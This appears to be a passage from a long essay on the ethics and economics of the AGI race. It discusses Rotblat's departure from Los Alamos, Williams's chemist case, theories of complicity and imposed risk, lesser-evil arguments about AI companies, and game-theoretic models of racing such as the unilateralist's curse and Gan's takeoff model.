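People also disagree about which outcome is worse. One commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent tyranny may accept a considerable risk of losing control to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator in the United States.

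Another commenter objected that the winning move is to reach an agreement, which is different from refusing to play. Tegmark's proposal falls between the two. He wants each country to set binding safety standards out of self-interest, allow AI tools that people can control, and keep AGI off the market until its developers can show they can control it. He expects the United States and China to then see the advantage of harmonising their rules. That may be too hopeful, but the plan doesn't require either country to trust the other at the start.

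The United States can't be sure that China will hold back, or that China would build AGI on the same schedule whatever America did. This uncertainty is as much a reason to find out what China is doing and to negotiate as it is to race.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. They learned during the project that Germany was not racing to build one, so their behaviour is a rare test of whether people stop when their reason for racing turns out to be wrong.

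Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler wouldn't dare to use one. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes him as saying he realised on arrival that his fear was groundless, because the bomb was taking an enormous effort even with America's resources. He stayed because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, but he told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that it wasn't why he left. Late in 1944, he learned that American investigators in Strasbourg had found no sign of a large German bomb project, and he decided to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

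Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, lists the reasons his more troubled colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most of the scientists, he says, had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman later admitted, ruefully, that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. In March 1945 Groves recorded a discussion in which he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat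 would remove "the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead".

Some of those who stayed were not deceiving themselves, since a physicist could sincerely believe that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. But scientists had begun the work for another reason, and few seem to have asked whether they would have joined for this new one.

Something similar may be happening with AI, where the feared rival has been Google, then OpenAI and now China. Each fear may be reasonable, but a developer that finds a new rival whenever an old one becomes less threatening will never have a reason to stop. Saunders's advice to write down the conditions for stopping in advance would help, as long as someone keeps checking whether they have been met. Rotblat could act on the evidence from Strasbourg because the Allies had sent people to look for it.

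His departure didn't stop the bomb, and it influenced nobody at the time because security officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The side effects that Glover describes came later. Rotblat moved into medical physics, helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

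Even so, he didn't trust himself to do better a second time. Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, he asked whether people had learned enough not to repeat their mistakes, and wrote, "I am not sure even about myself." He thought that people tend to abandon morality once a war begins, and that the important thing was to keep that from happening.

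## Complicity, integrity and risks imposed on others

When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, he knew that the bomb project would go on without him. If an act matters only for the difference it makes, his leaving hardly mattered at the time, yet many people admire him for it. They seem to believe that helping to build something terrible can be wrong even when refusing wouldn't prevent it. If they are right, a careful developer could lower the total risk from AI and still be doing wrong.

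### George the chemist

The standard example comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), he describes George, who has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's having to work is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster. He admits that the other chemist's zeal is part of the reason he wants George.

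In Jonathan Glover's version of the case, an equally good scientist would take the job. In Williams's version, the replacement would do more harm than George, so refusing makes things worse. This makes George's position more like that of a careful AI company that thinks people who are more reckless will take its place if it leaves.

Consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their results, think George should obviously take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will come more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, but he objected even more to how easily consequentialists reach it. Consequentialists hold people as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they do, while Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. If George has to take the job because of what his rival would do, then the rival's enthusiasm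 for weapons determines how George spends his working life, and George's own opposition to them is just one more preference in the sum.

Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning his ability to act on the convictions he takes most seriously. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) illustrates this with the example of a father who is committed to looking after his own son rather than children in general, even though other children may need him more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams tried in much of his work to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

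Williams didn't think integrity should always take priority. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. He thought Jim should probably accept.

Consequentialists can try to defend George's refusal by counting remote effects, such as his misery in the job or the bad precedent he would set by taking it. Williams anticipated this. He argued that if taking the job is right, George's misery about it is irrational from a consequentialist's point of view, and it would be odd to let it decide the matter. A more direct answer is to consider the people the weapons would kill, who would get little comfort from knowing that George had kept out of it. George's commitment also matters. If he wanted the world to have fewer chemical weapons, the job serves that commitment. If he only wanted not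 to make them himself, it is harder to see why his wish should outweigh other people's lives.

A frontier AI company is in a weaker position than George in one respect. George does good in the laboratory by working slowly. A careful developer at the frontier acts roughly as George would if he took the job, hired a thousand chemists and worked harder than his rival to gain influence over the weapons industry, and he would need a different defence for doing that.

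Integrity can give an individual a reason to stay at an AI company as well as a reason to leave. A safety researcher who is committed above all to preventing a catastrophe might feel just as alienated by a rule that kept her away from the models she most wants to study. So Jacob Coxon could leave Anthropic and Evan Hubinger could stay, both acting with integrity. This helps individuals deciding what to do with their own lives, but it gives much less guidance to a company with thousands of employees and shareholders.

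### How much blame each employee bears

Complicity means being morally responsible for a wrong because one contributed to it, even when others do it or would have done it anyway. Christopher Kutz's 2000 book *Complicity* starts from the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that no single airman made much difference to the firestorm. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable for what they did together, because each intended to do his part. On his view, people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong can't excuse themselves on the grounds that the result would have been the same without them.

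In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit without taking part in a shared plan. A person is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or are culpable for not knowing, that they are contributing and that it is wrong. Lepora and Goodin developed this account with aid workers in mind, who often have to make deals with militias to reach the sick and hungry.

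They also think that complicity comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a commentary on the book, gives their view as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the main wrong is, and contribution is how much the person added to it. Responsibility depends on how freely the person acted and how much they knew. If responsibility is zero, so is blame, so a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it. Contribution doesn't appear in the second half of the formula, so someone who wants the wrong to succeed and helps with it deserves some blame, however little the help achieves. According to *What is complicity?*, people bear the most blame when they act knowingly and freely, make an essential contribution and fully share the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody could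 put real numbers into the formula, but it shows which facts about a job matter.

Suppose for now that building AGI is wrong, and consider three people at the same company.

**A capabilities researcher** makes the next model more powerful. She acts freely, since she could easily find other work, and she can hardly claim ignorance when her chief executive warns of catastrophe. Her contribution is large if she is unusually good at the job, but smaller if someone equally good would replace her. Kutz would treat being replaceable as less of an excuse, because she is intentionally doing her part in building the system. Her hope that it won't kill anyone doesn't excuse her much either. Nobody at the company intends to cause a catastrophe, so she doesn't share in that purpose, but if the wrong lies in building AGI despite the danger, she fully shares the purpose of building it.

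A safety researcher probably knows more about the danger than a capabilities researcher does, which increases her responsibility. But her purpose is different, and her work may reduce the harm. She is like a doctor who treats patients in a warlord's camp. The doctor saves lives but may also help the warlord look legitimate, and a safety researcher can similarly make a dangerous company look trustworthy. How much blame she bears depends on the work she does. If she mostly makes the model pleasant enough to sell, her job is closer to capabilities work than its title suggests.

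**An accountant** contributes very little, and the company could replace him within weeks. He may not have thought much about AI, though that ignorance is getting harder to call innocent when the company's share prospectus mentions existential risk. On Lepora and Goodin's account, he bears a small amount of blame. On Kutz's account, his blame is less clear because it depends on whether he sees himself as helping to build AGI or as keeping a company's books. Other office workers can contribute a lot. A recruiter who persuades twenty excellent engineers to join has probably done more to speed up the company than most engineers.

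Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself but may be justified if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion for different reasons when he joined Anthropic. He thought that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is doing, but that a particular person's work can outweigh this. He had a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the safety researchers he knew at AI companies were right to be there. He also thought that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

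People find that easier to do before they join than after ten years of small concessions. According to Hugo Slim's review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin hope that organisations will notice their complicity before they cross a major threshold and become locked into a damaging path. Shaya Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's strategy changed describes the kind of drift they want to prevent.

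### Risks that nobody agreed to

All of this assumed that building AGI is wrong. If a company builds it carefully and wrongs nobody, its employees have nothing to be complicit in. The catastrophe may never happen, so the most plausible wrong is the risk itself, which the company imposes on people who didn't agree to it.

A good outcome wouldn't settle whether imposing the risk was wrong, since a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed. Tallarita (2026) points out in *Why would anyone build it?* that the atomic bomb hasn't wiped out humanity so far and has plausibly made another world war less likely, but that doesn't settle whether it was wrong to impose the risk of building it.

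Even sober drivers put other people at risk. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so an unqualified right against such risks would require drastic limits on everyone's freedom. He also thinks that anyone who takes rights seriously can't treat these risks as unimportant. Philosophers therefore have to work out when one person may expose another to a risk of death.

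Hansson (2013) asks in *Risk* whether a person's consent justifies exposing them to a risk, and what makes a distribution of risks fair. Conventional risk analysts mostly skip both questions. They use what Hansson calls collectivist risk-weighing, in which a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, no matter who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Doctors who run clinical trials usually follow a stricter rule, under which the risk to each patient must be worth taking for that patient.

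Hansson proposes that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override this right only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people both create and face the danger, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. A factory does not meet it if it poisons a village to make cheap goods for people elsewhere.

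Building AGI distributes risks and benefits unfairly. A few companies expose eight billion people to the danger, and those people impose no comparable risk on them. The benefits could reach a great many people, especially in medicine, but the companies' owners would get far more of the money than everyone else.

Racing is harder to justify on grounds of consent. *Risk Ethics* discusses contract theories, which base moral rules on an agreement among all members of society. The natural test for a risk is then whether everyone involved consents, or whether reasonable people would. Real consent from everyone is impossible to get, and one refusal would block any project. Elected governments can agree to some risks for their citizens, as they do with nuclear power stations, but the American government has no authority to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of people in Nigeria or Brazil. *rcc's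 Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes the chief executive of MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against superintelligence, as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". Carlsmith agrees that a private company shouldn't be able to put everyone alive in this kind of danger.

A careful developer has a good reply based on the other kind of consent. Johann Frick and some other philosophers think we should judge a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Suppose a vaccine will save thousands of children and kill a few, and nobody can tell in advance which children will die. Every child's chances improve, so no parent has a reasonable complaint beforehand. If a careful company really lowers the total risk, everyone's chance of surviving also improves. The company might compare itself to a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient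 without waiting for consent.

But the surgeon may presume consent only because the patient can't answer, whereas the public can be asked. The company could also make billions by concluding that building AGI is necessary, while a surgeon usually has no comparable stake in operating. So this reply gives a careful company a reason to ask people what they want and to let someone else check its estimate of the risk, but not the right to decide for them.

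### The people who would die waiting

A risk also has to be necessary for the benefit it is supposed to bring. If Dario Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases, going slowly would also harm people without their consent.

About 62 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Waiting a year would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. If AGI prevented only half of all deaths, a reduction of just under four tenths of a point would be enough. This rough estimate counts only people alive today, and including future generations would strengthen the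 case for waiting.

The medical argument is therefore a good reason to hurry only if extra time would add almost no safety. That could be the case if everybody wasted the time, or if less careful developers used it to catch up, but Amodei expects that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. In a rich country, an 85-year-old has a bit under a one-in-ten chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old has about a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Suppose that getting AGI a year sooner would save both from dying in that year but add two percentage points to the risk of extinction. That could be a good trade-off for the 85-year-old and a terrible one for the child. On Hansson's view, it needs to be good for both.

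Carlsmith thinks that even completely selfish people would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later and the time were spent learning how to make it safe. He concludes that medical and economic benefits don't currently justify building it, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it instead. Since he took a job at Anthropic while believing this, he can't easily be accused of looking for reasons to condemn the company.

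### The lesser evil

People who justify building superintelligence by saying that somebody else will build it anyway are claiming that building it is the lesser evil. This kind of defence is generally accepted in emergencies. Firefighters may demolish a house to keep a fire from destroying a town, although demolishing someone's house is ordinarily wrong. But the harm prevented usually has to be much greater than the harm done, and there must be no less harmful way to prevent it. Many people would add that whoever uses the defence shouldn't have helped cause the emergency.

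A careful developer could have trouble with the first limit. In the invented example from the previous section, the developer's participation lowered the total risk of catastrophe from 30% to about 27%. It removed 10 percentage points of risk from rivals but added about 7 from the developer's own model. Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one may doubt that this net reduction is enough to justify taking part. The developer can fairly reply that all the people it endangers, unlike the owner of the demolished house, are also people it protects.

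Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends a version of the lesser-evil argument. He would prefer everyone to agree on a pause, but he opposes telling the more careful companies to stop if the others won't. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander thinks both major American parties behave badly, but he votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't tell Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think any country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

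Pace answers with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are building an army to overthrow the government. Another group of citizens starts building its own army, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it as well. In another, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's and slightly smarter about safety.

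Pace's comparisons fit in one important way. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion and isn't threatening everyone on Earth, whereas a careful AI company is making the same kind of dangerous thing as its rivals. But his Mexican example puts the reader in charge of a government that can stop both armies. Most people would arrest both, which is a strong argument for a law that binds every AI company. The example is less useful for deciding what the second group should do when the government can't or won't stop the cartels, which is the situation Alexander has in mind.

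Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should, as the obvious first response, stop, and that "you need a damn good reason" to keep going. (SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the strategy he opposes.) Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, but he regards building such a thing as wrong on its face under deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. His demand puts the burden of proof on the people building AGI, though it leaves open that one of them could meet it. A developer with only a rough guess that it lowers the total risk probably hasn't met that burden.

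In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the rule that Alexander's careful companies would follow. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A company that races because it believes it is on the good side fails this test, because its opponents can sincerely believe the same about themselves. Glover dismissed the question "What if everyone did the same?" because his scientist was replaceable. That reply works less well for AI companies, because outsiders can often check whether a job has other qualified applicants, but nearly every developer thinks it is the careful one.

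Carlsmith had considered a similar objection a year earlier. He thought that if all the racers reasoned alike, each might have to follow the policy it wanted everyone to follow, and stop. But he replied that some racers say they will continue whatever others do, so one company's restraint can't be part of a policy they share. This reply is sound for those companies, but it doesn't cover rivals who would stop if others did. A developer that says it is racing only because of reckless rivals therefore has to find out which kind it faces.

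### A duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, writing as So8res in November 2026, left open whether a careful developer can be right to build superintelligence, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He claimed that such a developer must do everything in its power to change the circumstances, however those two questions are answered.

This duty follows from the lesser-evil defence. Jim may be right to shoot one captive to save nineteen. But suppose the captain made him the same offer every week, and Jim kept taking a fee for each shooting without telling anyone who could stop the captain. We would soon stop believing that he had no choice. Similarly, a developer that keeps building dangerous models because others are racing needs to be visibly trying to end the race. It also has to avoid making the race worse and then using that as an excuse.

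It is hard to decide how much "everything in your power" includes. Taken literally, it might require Anthropic to spend all its profits on campaigning for a treaty, and a company that did so might soon have no influence left. It is more reasonable to demand that Anthropic make large sacrifices when there is a real chance of changing the situation. Carlsmith was wary of arguments for Anthropic that rely on it doing good things at crippling cost to its business. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

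Being frank with the public is a much smaller sacrifice than that, but Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders have failed to do even this. In his September interview with Anderson Cooper, Amodei avoided the question about human extinction by insisting that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Viewers who believed him had less reason to demand the legal speed limit that he proposed two months later.

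## Economic and game-theory models of the race

Amodei has asked for a law that would slow his own company down, while the company keeps building AI. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because each company might prefer a slow race to a fast one and still do best by going fast for as long as the others do. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, call a situation a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Players can be in a Nash equilibrium even when all of them would prefer a different outcome.

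Since 2013, researchers have built several mathematical models of the AI race on this idea. The models are useful for working out which way an incentive pushes and under what assumptions. They can't be used to work out how likely a catastrophe is, because the modellers have to supply the most important numbers themselves.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of care, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works properly, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

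The result also depends on the range of skill, μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and on enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and nobody knows how skilled anyone is, each team's best choice of care is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so teams become less careful as their number or their enmity grows.

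When μ is 2, skill can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
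| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Cutting corners still improves its score as much as before. Knowing how the teams compare also raises the risk, because it gives both a weak team and a leader with a close rival a reason to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which extra teams can make the race safer. This happens when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. With μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

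The result about enmity supports Shaya Zarkesh's worry about Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI, since in this model such distrust is dangerous even if sincere. The result about knowledge seems to count against his praise for OpenAI's openness about its models' progress. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

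### The unilateralist's curse

Those teams cut corners because each wants to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that things can also go wrong among people who want only what is best for everyone. Suppose that any of several people could take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and that each will act if they estimate it would do more good than harm. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits.

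Suppose that starting a certain AI project would be harmful, and that each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If N developers could start it, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N. That is about 50% for four developers and more than 80% for ten, even though none of them is selfish or especially rash.

One of their historical examples is Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues, and so, on this account, started the British bomb project by himself. That probably overstates his part, since a memorandum by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to persuade the government in 1940. But other physicists may well have been keeping the same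 secret, and only one of them had to talk for it to get out.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position act alone less readily than their own judgement suggests. They could talk it over, defer to the group, or imagine that they are its most optimistic member and ask whether they would still go ahead. In one worked example with four people, each should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

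A careful developer can object that the model assumes an action is equally good or bad whoever takes it, whereas Anthropic's founders thought it mattered a great deal who built AI. That difference is real, but the curse can still arise in another form, because if many people consider starting a careful AI company, the ones who do will tend to be those with the highest opinion of their own carefulness. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, since they have read the same arguments and often worked in the same places. This means the simple formula exaggerates the effect of adding more developers, but also that the developers are more likely to all be wrong at once.

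The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. If a joint slowdown needs every company, the company with the lowest opinion of the idea can block it. Developers who want to correct for the curse should therefore be more reluctant both to build alone and to refuse a joint slowdown.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the argument, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many inventors and dissidents have defied a majority and been right. The objection is good when people can undo a mistake, but much weaker when the mistake could kill everyone.

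### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow anyone down

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that people may not race less as the possible disaster gets worse. In his model, two players, such as the United States and China, can each deploy AGI. Whoever goes first takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer equally if it isn't.

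Suppose deploying AGI costs 1, safe AGI is worth 4, and a catastrophe would cost each player 20. The system has an 80% chance of being safe. The player who goes first can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −1.8. The other player can expect −0.2 × 20, or −4, since it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of a prize. Each would therefore rather go first than second, even though going first loses money on average.

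If the loss from a catastrophe were 40, the player who went first could expect −5.8 and the other −8. Both would be worse off, but the gap between them would still be 2.2, so the incentive to go first would not change. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Players deploy at an expected loss over a range of prizes that he calls the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 1.25 to 6.25, and doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper end to 11.25.

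The weakest assumption is that a player who waits faces the same danger immediately, because its rival is certain to deploy. Tan defends this on the grounds that the race is already under way. But if the rival might also wait, and nothing happens when both do, waiting is better once the chance that the rival waits exceeds 55%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 40 rather than 20, that threshold falls to about 28%. So a worse catastrophe does deter players who have some hope that others will wait. RAND, an American research institute, drew a related conclusion from its own racing model. It expects incentives to favour acceleration until countries can use common knowledge of the risks to coordinate.

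#### Racing because a rival seems less safe

Tan also considers a player who distrusts its rival's safety work. If the player believes its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, its expected loss from letting the rival go first is 6 instead of 4, so going first is worth 2 more. If the loss from a catastrophe were 40, going first would be worth 4 more. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Fear of catastrophe had no effect when the players trusted each other equally, but here it makes the most worried player hurry the most. In the example, that player would deploy AGI even if the AGI itself were worth nothing.

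The player could be right if its rival is certain to deploy and really is less careful, since going first then cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. But if the rival believes the same about itself, both hurry. Hurrying also reduces the safety advantage. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. On his curve, if four years of research make AGI 80% likely to be safe, three years make it only 70% likely. A developer with a ten-point advantage would lose all of it by deploying a year early.

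One of Tan's remedies is a large deposit that developers would make before deploying AGI and forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice one player's loss from a catastrophe, and he admits that nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were extinction. A smaller deposit would still deter developers somewhat. Another remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. If that share were half, nobody would gain by going first. In the example above, about 44% would be enough to stop the players deploying before it was in their joint interest.

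Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters that people survive, won't slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. The evidence since the break-in at Hugging Face is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some training, but neither has left the race.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead companies to deploy too early to gain an advantage, or to hold back so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. They find a race to the bottom more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. Companies can learn from a rival's accident only if they survive it, so this reason for holding back doesn't apply to accidents that would kill everyone.

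### How the number of companies changes the race

Tan models a race between two players. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask what happens as the number of companies grows. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but slows the company down. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

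There is also a critical number of companies, below which a company that reaches AGI can expect to gain. With more companies than that, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda gave the reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works: "Because other firms are racing." A company that stayed out would suffer the catastrophe too, so it may as well try to win.

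Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of companies. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few companies, since each has more to spend on safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A government that restricted computing power in an industry with only a few companies could therefore make AGI less safe.

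A company that could credibly promise to go more slowly and spend more on safety would lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them might end up better off. The same reasoning explains why a company might want regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule for everyone relieves the pressure to keep up. Amodei's call for a speed limit therefore makes sense even if he is thinking only of Anthropic's interests. Someone with better motives would make the same call, so the model can't be used to infer his motives.

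The result about extra companies depends on the industry's total resources staying fixed. Anthropic's founders brought new money into the field rather than just taking part of OpenAI's budget. In the model, new money brings AGI even closer, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Nobody knows what that number is for the real industry.

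### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much faster companies develop AI because they are competing. In the paper's economic model, three identical labs go through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between serving customers and making its AI more capable. Danger rises as the AI becomes more capable and falls as safety knowledge builds up.

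When the three labs race, they devote half their computing power to making models more capable. Takeoff takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a single rule set the pace for all three to maximize their combined value, takeoff would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 5.8%.

Gan explains the difference by comparing how much a month's delay must reduce the total danger before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25%. For a racing lab, it must be at least 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. One reason is that each lab counts only its own third of the harm that its speed adds. The larger reason is that slowing down improves its rivals' chances of winning the market. In the model, a lab that is a year ahead of a rival is two and a half times as likely to win.

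| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race, with 5% of computing power for safety | 75% |
| One lab slows almost to a stop and the others race | 57% |
| Three labs race, with 25% for safety | 53.6% |
| A common rule that can delay AI by at most a year | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit, 5% for safety | 5.8% |
| A common rule with no time limit, 25% for safety | 4.1% |

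In the model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety helps less than one might hope, because the labs respond by racing harder. They put all the rest into more capable models and leave none for customers. This part of the response is probably exaggerated, since real companies need customers to pay for the computers and couldn't do without them for long. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it lowers the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

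When one lab slows down alone, the others cut the share of computing power they use for more capable models from 50% to 35%. The risk falls by 18 points, but only about 4 of those come from the rivals' response, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% without it. The rest comes from having one fewer lab doing dangerous work at full speed. The rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what the labs are worth without it. If the prize is smaller than Gan assumes, a slight slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up. The credible promises that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend may therefore not always work as they expect.

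The race would also slow down if every lab published its discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge is dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are but can't copy what makes them strong. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best ideas to themselves, and their foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish.

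Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore doesn't provide independent evidence that they will.

The model's figures of 69 months and 5.8% depend on the generous assumption that safety knowledge accumulates steadily with time, so that a month spent studying an older AI model is worth as much as a month with the newest. Amodei implied the opposite when he compared studying the models of 2023 to experimenting on bacteria. If extra time produced no safety knowledge, even the common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. The ideal rule would be close to a six-year halt, which no government has proposed, and the model doesn't include a foreign rival that could take advantage of it.

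If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. So it is fairly safe to conclude that competition makes labs go faster than they would jointly choose to, at least if waiting teaches them something useful. How much difference competition makes is still largely a guess.

### Why racing undermines safety research

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the broader case that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, using scores that someone in favour of racing might accept. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

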